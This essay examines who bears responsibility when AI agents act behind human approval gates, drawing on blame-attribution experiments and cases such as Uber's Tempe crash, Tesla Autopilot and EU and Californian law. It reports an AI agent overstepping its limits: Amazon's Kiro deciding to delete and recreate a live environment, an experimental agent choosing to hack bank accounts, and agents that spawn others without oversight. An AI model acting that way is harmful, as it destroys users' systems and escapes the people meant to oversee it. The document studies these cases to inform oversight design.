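The scheme also gives an odd result for many gates. If the agent tries something else after each refusal, the engineer's answers change what it does next, so 300 hurried clicks would count as involved interaction. Chiodo and colleagues warn against mistaking the quantity of interaction for its quality. Their categories are therefore best combined with Sterz and colleagues' conditions, which cover what the person understood.

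The set-ups tend to fail in different ways. A trivial monitor is likely to grow tired, trust the machine too much, or lack the courage to stop it. With endpoint action, the outcome depends on one decision, which a confusing screen or too little time can ruin. Involved interaction gives the person the most influence, but small misjudgements can accumulate over many exchanges. Chiodo and colleagues want guidelines to account for these differences and expectations to match what the person can do. By that standard, we could blame a trivial monitor for failing to stop an obviously dangerous plan, but not for failing to suggest a better one.

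Some products already let people do more than approve actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two options in Amazon's software for building agents. A person can confirm a proposed action, or take back control to change its details or add information before it runs. An engineer with the second option could limit the clean-up to entries from before last year, so she would also bear more responsibility.

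Chiodo and colleagues think there is an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a result and assigning responsibility for it. When a person works closely with the machine, the trail of questions and answers helps to explain the result, but it mixes her contribution with the machine's, which makes responsibility harder to assign. When she only gives a single approval at the end, her part is clear. But this clarity can mislead, because the approver becomes a crumple zone precisely because it is easy to say who clicked "approve". Chiodo and colleagues share this concern, and are wary of holding the human liable in any of the set-ups unless she was malicious or seriously negligent.

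### From single approvals to batches

Romanchuk and Bondar see three ways out of the vacuum. A company can slow its agents down until people can keep up. It can make someone responsible for whole batches of decisions or for the system, instead of for each decision. Or it can accept responsibility as an organisation and let the system decide.

The first is the simplest, but it gives up much of the benefit of using agents. The second can save a lot of time if the requests belong together. Suppose 250 of the engineer's 300 requests are steps in five clean-up jobs, and the other 50 are unrelated. If she can understand a whole job in 40 minutes, the five jobs take 200 minutes, and the other requests take another 200 at four minutes each. She needs 400 minutes instead of 1,200, which fits into an eight-hour day.

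Reviewing actions in batches can also make patterns easier to see. Someone who saw the secretary agent's twelve refusals together might notice that nine of them went to students. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the reviewer all the changes at once. For irreversible actions such as deletions, the agent would have to work on a copy first so that the reviewer could still prevent them.

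There is some evidence that people take larger units more seriously. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but only 3% of single permission requests. They may reject many plans because they want a different design rather than because they see a danger. A plan is also only a statement of what the agent intends to do. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to treat it as a faithful guide to what the agent will do, but someone still has to compare the plan with the agent's actions.

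Being responsible for the whole system changes what a person can be blamed for. Suppose the operations manager owns the approval process and spends two hours a day examining 30 of that day's 300 approvals in detail. If three of the 30 are wrong, about 30 of the 300 may be. She is to blame if she sees this and changes nothing. If the process is as good as anyone could reasonably make it, she isn't to blame for an error that gets through, though she must still answer to the customers for it. As with anyone a company names as accountable, holding her responsible is fair only if she has the authority to change the system, including the staffing, the gate's rules and the number of agents.

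Romanchuk and Bondar admit that the third way out does not fill the vacuum for single decisions and only makes it official. For routine actions that may be an improvement, since the company already decides how the system works and could no longer name an engineer as responsible in its place. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and it calls its classifier "arguably a regression" for anyone who checks every action carefully. A company should therefore find out which errors the engineer catches before removing her. If she misses almost all planted errors, even with enough time and a clear interface, customers lose little protection without her, and she no longer risks being blamed for decisions she did not really make.

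## Whom do people blame when a gate was in place?

The engineer on call may have had too little time and information to deserve much blame for the lost records, but the customers may blame her anyway. Psychologists study such reactions with vignettes, which are short stories about an accident followed by questions about who is responsible. Different groups read versions that differ in one detail, so if the groups' average answers differ, that detail is probably the reason.

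Most of these experiments concern hospitals, cars and banks rather than gated agents. But they vary factors that a gate changes, such as whether a person had to approve the machine's decision, whether the person could have stopped it, and how many parts the system had.

### In the loop or on it

*In the loop, out of sync* describes two experiments with 780 participants in total. The experiments used a story in which a hospital uses an AI system to decide which patients need help first. The system wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

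In the first experiment, 260 people each read one of three versions, in which the nurse had to authorise the system's decisions (in the loop), intervened only when necessary (on the loop), or had no control once the system was running (out of the loop). Ratings of the AI were about the same in all three. Ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board were similar whether the nurse was in or on the loop, but differed significantly when she was out of it. The difference was more than 1.39 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers vary) for the nurse, which is very large, and more than 0.73 for the staff and the board.

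Regulators and scholars treat the distinction between being in the loop and being on it as important, so this indifference to it is surprising. It makes some sense, because the nurse could have prevented the death in both versions. But noticing one bad decision among hundreds is harder than answering a question about each one with time to do so.

The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. When it failed them, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but there was no detectable effect on their ratings of the AI or the nurse. The paper calls the effects on the staff and the board "pronounced", but they accounted for only about 2% of the variation that the loop did not explain in ratings of the staff, and about 3% in ratings of the board.

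The result for the nurse matters more. Participants did not find her more excusable when nobody understood the system's limits, though they should have, since she presumably didn't understand them either. They may have thought that she could still look at the patient herself, but we would also expect this result if she were a moral crumple zone.

### A control that nobody can use

*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) found that people blame the human more for a machine's mistakes when the machine has a manual mode, even if the human had no time or ability to use it.

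In one of the experiments that Dinerstein (2024) describes in *The Illusion of Control*, 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car that swerves into traffic and badly injures two people. Half read that the car could only drive itself, and the other half that it also had a manual mode, which the owner had chosen not to use. The second group condemned the owner more. Both groups held the manufacturer more liable than the owner, but the second group held the manufacturer less liable than the first group did. The researchers found the same pattern with a robot surgeon that cut a healthy artery, an AI that missed a tumour, and a program that put all of a widow's money into one company.

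A further experiment with 454 Americans investigated the reason. When the car had a manual mode, participants were more inclined to think that the owner had caused the accident and could have avoided it. They still blamed him when they were told that the AI was less likely to make mistakes than a human driver.

Blaming a car's owner more because the car has a manual mode seems to be a mistake. He has one more decision to answer for, because he could have driven the car himself, but letting it drive was sensible if it drives better than he does. And if he could not reach the controls in time, the manual mode gave him no way to prevent the crash.

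Gates may lead people to make the same mistake. Suppose the engineer's screen has a stop button that takes ten seconds to reach, while the agent can delete a table in less than a second. The button would be too slow to save any records, but customers would probably blame her more, and the gate maker less, because it was there.

### When the person and the machine both fail

When a person approves a harmful action, a machine has usually proposed it, so both have gone wrong. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on shared driving that come close to this situation. Each car has a main driver and a second driver whose job is to step in, and either can be a human or a machine. The main driver heads for a pedestrian, the second driver does nothing, and the pedestrian dies.

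When both drivers made a mistake, participants blamed the human more than the machine, whichever was the main driver. In one experiment, 786 Americans rated a machine that was the main driver at 57 out of 100 for blame and causation when its backup was a human, but 68 when its backup was another machine, although it had done the same thing in both cases. When only one driver made a mistake, participants mainly blamed that driver, whether human or machine.

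*Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found no such leniency towards machines. In three studies with 628 people, a human and a machine each acted independently in settings that included driving, medicine and war. Participants blamed whichever one had violated a norm, regardless of which was human. In the cars discussed earlier, one driver supervised the other, and people may expect more of a human who shares a task with a machine than of one who works alongside it.

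In Meier and colleagues' third study, the more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. This conflicts with the view that several people can each be responsible for the whole of a harm. If the gate maker's carelessness comes to light, people may blame the engineer less. This is justified if a fault in the gate also shows that she had less information than they assumed, but not if she saw exactly what the command would do.

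### Warnings and workflows

When a gate refers a command to a person, it also warns her that the command may be dangerous. Radiologists receive similar warnings from AI systems that read scans. In an experiment described by Penn State, 282 people read about a radiologist who found no bleeding in a patient's brain although the AI had correctly flagged the scan as abnormal. Nearly 75% said he had failed in his duty of care if he had read the scan only once, after the warning, compared with 53% if he had also read it before the warning.

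The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, but reading the scan twice is evidence of care, so it is reasonable, up to a point, to blame him less when he read it twice. However, the hospital may have decided how often radiologists read each scan. He would then receive more blame for reading it once because of his employer's choice. An engineer might likewise receive more blame if her company showed her the gate's warning before she could form her own view.

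Blame also depends on what people know about the machine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a related experiment in which half of the participants sided with the patient when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed. The proportion fell to a third when participants learned how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan. A company that publishes how often its gate misses something might therefore protect its engineers from some blame.

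Ignoring a machine's advice can also attract blame. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, note that lay jurors in American experiments were more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting an AI's recommendation than for following it. If the same is true of software, an engineer who worries about blame has a reason to accept the gate's decision even when she doubts it.

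### How much the machine decided

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much an AI agent decided for itself before it hacked into bank accounts. Between 50 and 60 people read each version of the scenario and rated how much the user and the AI were each to blame, from 0 to 100.

| What led to the hacking | Blame of the user | Blame of the AI |
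|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

It is reasonable to blame a user less for a harmless request than for a criminal one. It is less clear why participants blamed the user in the last row, who had not set the goal, as much as the user who had. They may have thought that anyone who uses such an agent takes on some responsibility for what it does.

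Participants blamed humans more than machines that did the same thing. When a person obeyed an AI's instruction to hack the accounts, participants rated the person's blame at 87, compared with 47 for an AI that obeyed a person. This seems fair, because the person could have understood that hacking was wrong and refused.

Some of the participants' other judgments are harder to defend. In one version, the developer had skipped safety tests that might have revealed the danger. Participants blamed the user less, even though this version also said the user had left the agent unsupervised. In another, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the work and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, although the user's part in the story was the same. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility across the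 parts of the system.

A gate may reduce blame of the deployer simply by making the system more complicated. That would be a poor reason to blame the deployer less, since a company cannot reduce its fault by installing useless checks. The evidence for this effect is only suggestive, because Carro and Lagnado divided an AI in two rather than adding a check, and they compared groups recruited for different experiments.

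### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

Many people blame the AI itself, although it cannot compensate anyone. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to each act as a juror in two of four invented cases and to divide the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI. In one case, an AI deleted a business's data from a shared server. The victim, who managed the server, had ignored two emails recommending backups. Of the jurors whose answers passed the researchers' checks, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case.

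The researchers then told the jurors that an AI cannot be legally at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again without it. One juror had first given 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The second time, this juror lowered the deployer's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%. If the deployer had taken over the AI's share, much as an employer answers for an employee, its own share would have risen to 55%.

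In 71 of the 97 cases where jurors had blamed the AI, they moved at least some of its share to the victim or the user. Many may have just increased everyone's share in proportion. But in 26 of the 95 cases where the researchers could account for this, the share given to the victim or the user still rose more than proportionally. So when people learn that they cannot blame the machine, they do not always shift the blame to the company that chose to use it.

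It is unclear whether people blame an AI because they think it has a mind. Joo, in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that seeing a human-like mind in an AI makes people blame it more. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between blaming the AI and believing that AI systems can plan or feel pain. Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, found that blame depends on whether people think a party had a duty to prevent the harm and could have done so, and that seeing a mind in the AI affects blame only indirectly. This could reconcile the other two findings.

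### What overseers feel

People in the loop may assign blame differently from people who read about them. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 volunteers watch ten videos of simulated drone flights. Each time the drone ran into trouble, the volunteer had seven seconds to choose an action, such as flying higher or landing immediately. Every volunteer saw six actions on the screen, but for some an AI had greyed out the ones it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one available. In the first nine flights, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI never greyed it out.

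Volunteers with only one available action felt less responsible for the last crash than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. Only the volunteers with one action were significantly more accurate. *Give Me a Choice* (2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that these volunteers also decided faster and felt less autonomous.

Accuracy improved because the AI had already found the right answer when only one action was left, not because the volunteers judged better. They only had to accept that action. Volunteers could reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of their decisions because doing nothing could not save the drone. An engineer who refuses a deletion usually loses nothing, so being able to approve or refuse gives her more control than it gave the volunteers.

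The volunteers rated their responsibility for the tenth flight, which the researchers had made impossible to save. Those who could choose among several actions felt more responsible than those who had only one, although none of them could have prevented the crash. Observers similarly blame the owner of a car that has a manual mode. Both overseers and observers respond to the appearance of a choice, even when no choice would have helped.

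Faas and colleagues see their results as promising for designers, who may be able to remove bad options without making overseers feel less responsible. But they warn that a designer could exploit this by offering pseudo-choices. For example, a gate that let the engineer choose between two equally harmful clean-up plans might make her feel responsible without giving her any way to protect the records.

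Their summary says that ratings of the AI's and the developer's responsibility did not change with the number of actions. The detailed results support this for the developer, but volunteers with one action and those with six differed significantly in their ratings of the AI.

### Judging oneself and judging others

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) compared the two points of view directly in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. They ran four studies, with 1,801 people in total, about a two-member team at a bank in which the second member was either a human colleague or an AI. In the last study, an audit found the team responsible for discriminatory lending, but the story did not say which member had made the mistake. Some of the 601 participants imagined being on the team, while others judged a team member called Jo. They assigned responsibility by moving a slider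 between the two members, where 100 meant that the person they were judging (themselves or Jo) was entirely responsible.

| Whose responsibility | With a colleague | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| One's own | 45 | 56 |
| Jo's | 55 | 64 |

Working with an AI instead of a colleague increased the human's share by about ten points from either point of view. Participants also assigned themselves a smaller share than they assigned Jo, by a similar amount. In another of the studies, the AI had much the same effect whether participants were judging a filing error or falsified financial information. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect partly to a belief that an AI has less autonomy than a human colleague.

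They think an even split would have been correct because nothing in the story suggested that either member was more at fault, but that is doubtful. If an AI cannot be morally responsible, it should not receive half of the responsibility, so the shift towards the human may be partly reasonable. That does not mean the human is to blame, since she may have done nothing wrong. The slider did not let participants say that neither member was responsible, or that the bank or the developer was.

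The gap between how responsible overseers feel and how much observers blame them may be wider when the overseer has little real choice. The drone volunteers felt less responsible when they had only one action left, but observers tend to blame a person more if she had any way to intervene, even one she could not use. This comparison relies on different experiments, since nobody asked observers to judge the drone volunteers. If the comparison holds, an engineer who approves hundreds of requests a day may feel that the gate has already made the decision, while customers who see her name in the log think it was hers.

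### What stories and questionnaires leave out

The word "responsible" is ambiguous in these experiments too. The drone volunteers rated the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone." A volunteer could agree because she pressed the button, without thinking she deserved blame. The bank study used a similar word, while Carro and Lagnado asked about blame and causation separately. Differences between the experiments' results may therefore come from the wording of the questions as well as from the scenarios.

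A vignette also settles facts that people would dispute after a real accident. Readers of the story about the car know that it had a manual mode, but real customers would first have to find out what the engineer's screen showed and how many requests she had that day. They would probably learn this from the company, which has an interest in whom they blame.

In Nyilasy and colleagues' first study, 302 people imagined being on the bank's team. Those with an AI partner took on seven more points of responsibility on average than those with a colleague, but their answers also varied more, with a standard deviation of 33 points instead of 24. Having an AI partner seems to have made people disagree more about how responsible they were.

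People's explanations of their judgments may not be their real reasons. After jurors had assigned fault, Nguyen and colleagues told some of them about a rule under which a deployer with at least 51% of the fault might have to pay all of the victim's compensation. One juror then raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%. In explaining the change, the juror did not mention the rule but assumed that the deployer had promised to keep a manuscript safe, which the story did not say. Such changes were rare. Jurors told about rules of this kind crossed the relevant threshold in 10 of 258 cases, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who were not told.

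We also can't infer from the answers what people would do. Someone who gives the nurse a high score may still forgive her in person, and one who accepts responsibility in a questionnaire may not apologise to a real customer. The volunteers also did not risk losing a real drone.

### Do people's judgments show who is responsible?

A theory of responsibility has to start from some judgments about cases. Philosophers are a small group, and many already have a theory to defend, so their judgments may be no better than anyone else's. If nearly everyone disagrees with a theory about who is to blame, the theory may not be about what people ordinarily mean by blame. Carro and Lagnado add that courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm.

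People's judgments of fault also tend to follow duty and ability. Nguyen and colleagues asked their jurors whether each party had a duty to prevent the harm and whether it was able to. In 84% of the comparisons between parties for which these answers differed, the party with more of these features received at least as much of the fault. Assigning the jurors' shares at random would have produced this result in about 58% of comparisons. Most theories of responsibility also consider duties and abilities, which is some reason to trust people's judgments about cases that the theories do not settle.

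But people also respond to things that should not matter. An unusable manual mode does not give a driver more control, and dividing an AI into two parts does not make its user more careful. People's judgments can still be useful evidence, but they are poor evidence about the features that seem to distort them. A gate adds several of these features, such as an approval button or an extra component.

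A defender of ordinary judgments could reply that calling a manual mode irrelevant begs the question, because it assumes that responsibility requires usable control. People who blame the driver may be rejecting that assumption. Experiments can show that a feature affects blame, but not whether it should.

A fairer test would show each participant both versions of the story, with and without the unusable manual mode, and ask whether the difference should affect how much the driver is to blame. If most participants say no, their considered judgment agrees with the theory and only their first reaction conflicts with it. If they still say yes after learning that the driver had no time to use the manual mode, philosophers would have to take the disagreement more seriously.

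*In the loop, out of sync* gives a different reason to consider public opinion. If the rules for assigning responsibility seem arbitrary to the public, people may stop supporting them and then stop complying with them. This is a good reason for lawmakers to explain their rules, and perhaps sometimes to adjust them, but it is not evidence about who is at fault. For example, if most customers blame an engineer who could not have understood the command, the company has a reason to tell them about her workload but no reason to agree with them.

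## How have courts, lawmakers and companies assigned responsibility for failures?

Prosecutors, juries and companies have to decide whom to charge, who pays and what to change, even when the philosophical question of blame is still open. Three accidents are useful to compare because their safeguards differed. Uber had switched off a safeguard, and Tesla had never built the ones its critics wanted. Amazon's agent normally asked for approval, but an engineer was using it with broader permissions than the company expected.

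### Uber's test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was testing the car, a modified Volvo. Its employee Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber had also made its software wait one second before braking hard, because it worried about false alarms. This "action suppression" worked much like a gate, holding back an emergency stop while the system checked the hazard again or Vasquez took control. The system did not alert her when the second began.

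The timings below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What happened, or would have happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Uber's software detects Herzberg but takes her for a vehicle |
| 2.5 | Volvo's system would have sounded a warning |
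| 1.4 | Volvo's system would have started to brake |
| 1.2 | Uber's software recognises an emergency and begins its one-second wait |
| 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The wait ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel |

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software could not have avoided hitting Herzberg without exceeding the braking limit Uber had set. Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to soften a collision.

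The Volvo timings come from a simulation in which Volvo tried 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. With Volvo's braking switched on, the car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in a good result. But a British research centre repeated the scene on a test track with a dummy and a standard Volvo, and it also found that the car either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

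Vasquez could probably have prevented the death too. The street was lit, she had a clear view, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to react. Her personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said that it was on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). That would be a somewhat better excuse, but the NTSB found that her personal phone had distracted her.

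Uber had good reason to expect this kind of distraction. In the eleven months to February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It had cameras pointed at its operators but seldom checked the recordings. In autumn 2017, it removed the second employee from each car, which allowed it to run more cars. It trained operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, but its software did not account for them.

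Uber had serious reasons for switching off the Volvo braking. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. But Uber solved both problems within nine months of the crash, and it also removed the one-second wait.

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part and suggested that the police investigate Vasquez further (Fortune, 2019). The prosecutor gave no reasons for clearing the company, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

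Vasquez had a clear view of the road and the means to stop the car, so she was at fault and not simply a moral crumple zone. But the NTSB describes long lapses of attention as a typical effect of supervising a machine, and it found that Uber had done too little to guard against them. Uber was like the manager who switched off the database gate, and also like someone who designs a job that people tend to do badly. The criminal case therefore covered only part of the responsibility. The prosecutor may still have been right about the law, since carelessness is not always a crime.

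The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the "probable cause" and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent future ones and does not assign blame, so these findings are not a ranking of blame.

### Tesla and the limits it never built

In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to supervise it. It limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone, bent down to find it, ran a stop sign and hit a parked car. The impact pushed the parked car into Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured.

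The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the undisputed facts. The car detected the stop sign, the parked car and a pedestrian, but sounded no alarm and did not brake. Tesla's manual warned drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla had not built a gate to enforce that limit, so McGee could use the feature on a two-lane country road.

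Tesla's Autopilot had a weak gate for inattentive drivers, which suspended the feature after repeated warnings. McGee had triggered 23 suspensions in three months. He often pulled over briefly, then turned Autopilot back on and continued. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

The victims' lawyers argued that the car should have had three more safeguards: a limit on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. Tesla replied that Autopilot had nothing to do with the crash, which "was caused by a distracted driver" (Fortune, 2025).

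Considerable evidence supported Tesla's reply. McGee admitted that watching the road was his job and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. The victims' experts accepted that he might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and that restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would not have stopped him from accelerating. But McGee testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Judge Beth Bloom ruled that his carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

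In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the victims. The jury ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensation, which implies a total of about $129 million, and $200 million in punitive damages. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the case as pending that summer.

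This result fits the facts better than the Tempe result, because both McGee and Tesla could have prevented the death and the jury held both responsible. It is harder to say whether Tesla's share should have been a third, but the exact share matters more for compensation than for blame.

The punitive damages are closer to a moral judgement. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the jury could award them only for serious misconduct such as gross negligence, meaning recklessness that amounted to "conscious disregard or indifference" to people's lives or safety. The record of 23 suspensions is some evidence that Tesla knew how McGee was driving, but weaker evidence that anyone there had looked at his record and decided to do nothing.

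The verdict also shows how much liability can depend on who gets hurt. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025), and in most American states a driver who was 67% at fault would receive nothing. If the driver had been the one hurt, Tesla could have owed no compensation for the same design and the same degree of fault.

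### Amazon's coding agent

In December 2025, part of an Amazon cloud service that customers use to track their spending went down. The Financial Times reported in February that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage lasted 13 hours, according to The Standard's summary of that report.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the event extremely limited and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. A spokesperson told the technology site The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless users configure it otherwise, but that the engineer had been using "a role with broader permissions than expected".

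Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool, or by hand. Gizmodo objected that although a person could have made this mistake, an AI agent did. Both are correct, because Kiro's decision was one cause of the outage, and the excessive permissions would have been a mistake no matter who or what used them.

The phrase "user error" is less helpful because it does not distinguish the engineer who used the role from whoever had configured it. If someone else gave the engineer too much access and nothing on the screen showed this, the engineer may have done nothing wrong. The phrase is fairer if the engineer knew about the access and let the agent work unsupervised. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and that the result was "entirely foreseeable".

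After the outage, Amazon required a second person to review access to live systems, which it could have done earlier. Amazon had built the agent, deployed it and employed the engineer, so the company must answer for the outage whichever of its staff was at fault. The cause Amazon gave publicly is real, but it does little to show who should have prevented the outage.

Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that when an agent deletes a live system, its decision results from permissions people defined and a deployment people authorised. Amazon's "not AI" explanation is close to this view. Amazon and its critics can agree that people were responsible but still disagree about which people.

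### What European law asks of a gate

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between those who build a system and those who use it. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its results and stop it, and the design must help them stay aware that they may trust it too much. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

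These duties resemble the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. A deployer that sent one engineer 300 approval requests a day would struggle to claim it had supported her properly. But "high-risk" mostly means certain listed uses, such as hiring, credit and education, and the safety components of some products. An agent that tidies a customer database would probably not qualify.

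Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from August 2026. Medsker and Virmani report that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has delayed meaningful enforcement until 2027–2028. They add that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove their claims. So as of December 2026, the two articles are better evidence of what lawmakers think a careful company should do than of what regulators can enforce.

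Neither article determines who compensates the victim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive partly settles this by treating software as a product and making the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, even if nobody was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market or enter service after that date.

One of its provisions covers products whose purpose is to prevent damage, a description that fits gates closely. A court deciding whether such a product was defective must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. A gate maker could not avoid liability by arguing that its gate had only failed to stop the harm, not caused it. It could still argue that nobody was entitled to expect a perfect gate, particularly if it had published how often the gate missed dangerous actions.

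The directive also does not let a manufacturer pay less when a third party helped to cause the damage. If the Tesla case had arisen under this rule and the court had found the car defective, Tesla would have owed the victims the whole $129 million in compensation, not a third of it. It could then have tried to recover McGee's share from him. An engineer's careless approval would not reduce what the maker of a defective gate owed an injured customer. The maker could pay less if the customer was also at fault.

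The directive would not help everyone in the database case. It covers the destruction of data unless the data is used for professional purposes, so it probably would not cover the company's own business records. A customer who lost family photographs would have a better claim. The directive is also aimed mainly at manufacturers, so a company that only uses someone else's agent would more often face claims for negligence or breach of contract.

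### Can a company blame the machine or the user?

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes AB 316 as one of several ways the law is starting to deal with AI agents.

Under AB 316, a defendant can still contest liability by disputing that its agent caused the harm, arguing that the harm was unforeseeable, or pointing to another person's fault. The law prevents a company from using Matthias's responsibility gap as a defence by claiming that "the agent decided to delete the table". The company can still claim that "our engineer approved the deletion" or "the gate maker sold us a faulty gate", and the law may even make it more tempting to blame the person nearest the failure.

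In 2024, Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot, which had promised a customer a discount, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told customers.

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI-written summaries above its search results, according to the security expert Bruce Schneier in *AI and Liability* (2026). Google had tried to place responsibility on users, arguing that they can check the summaries and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this defence and regarded the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

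This result is sensible because Google offers a summary so that people do not have to read all the pages behind it, and few will check every one. More importantly, the person who could check is often not the person who gets hurt. Schneier mentions the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, whom Google's AI falsely identified as a sex offender. MacIsaac could not make other people check the claim. Likewise, the database customers suffer if the engineer fails to check a command, but they cannot check it themselves.

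Under the ruling, as in the argument about approvers, giving someone an opportunity to catch an error is not enough to transfer responsibility for it. Human checks can still matter, because a trained engineer whose job is to examine commands has duties that an ordinary reader does not.

People also cannot approve actions they have no right to permit. In March 2026 an American court temporarily barred the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent from using customers' Amazon accounts because Amazon had not authorised the access, even though the customers had asked the agent to do so. PYMNTS reported in June that the case had gone to an appeal court. The user may therefore be the wrong person to approve an agent's action at a gate.

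A deployer can also shift liability by contract, by having its gate maker promise to cover any losses, but the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted by PYMNTS, warns that such agreements "do not bind consumers or regulators". Suppliers may also be liable. An American court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against the software company Workday, on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. Even so, Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models.

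### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose borrowing from medieval English animal law, which distinguished between ordinary dogs, dangerous dogs with owners, wild foxes and wolves. They would similarly classify AI systems by how much risk a system poses and whether any person or organisation can answer for it. The examples in the table come from Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026).

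| | Someone is accountable | No one is clearly accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot for business owners | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents without human oversight |

AI systems can be compared to animals. Some are like Pomeranians, whose owners have to correct their mistakes and compensate the people they harm. Others are like pit bulls, which need closer regulation but also have owners who can be liable. A third kind is like foxes, which people mostly tolerate, although someone who deliberately released a malicious model, or was extremely careless, could still be liable. A fourth kind is like wolves, which people in medieval England hunted down.

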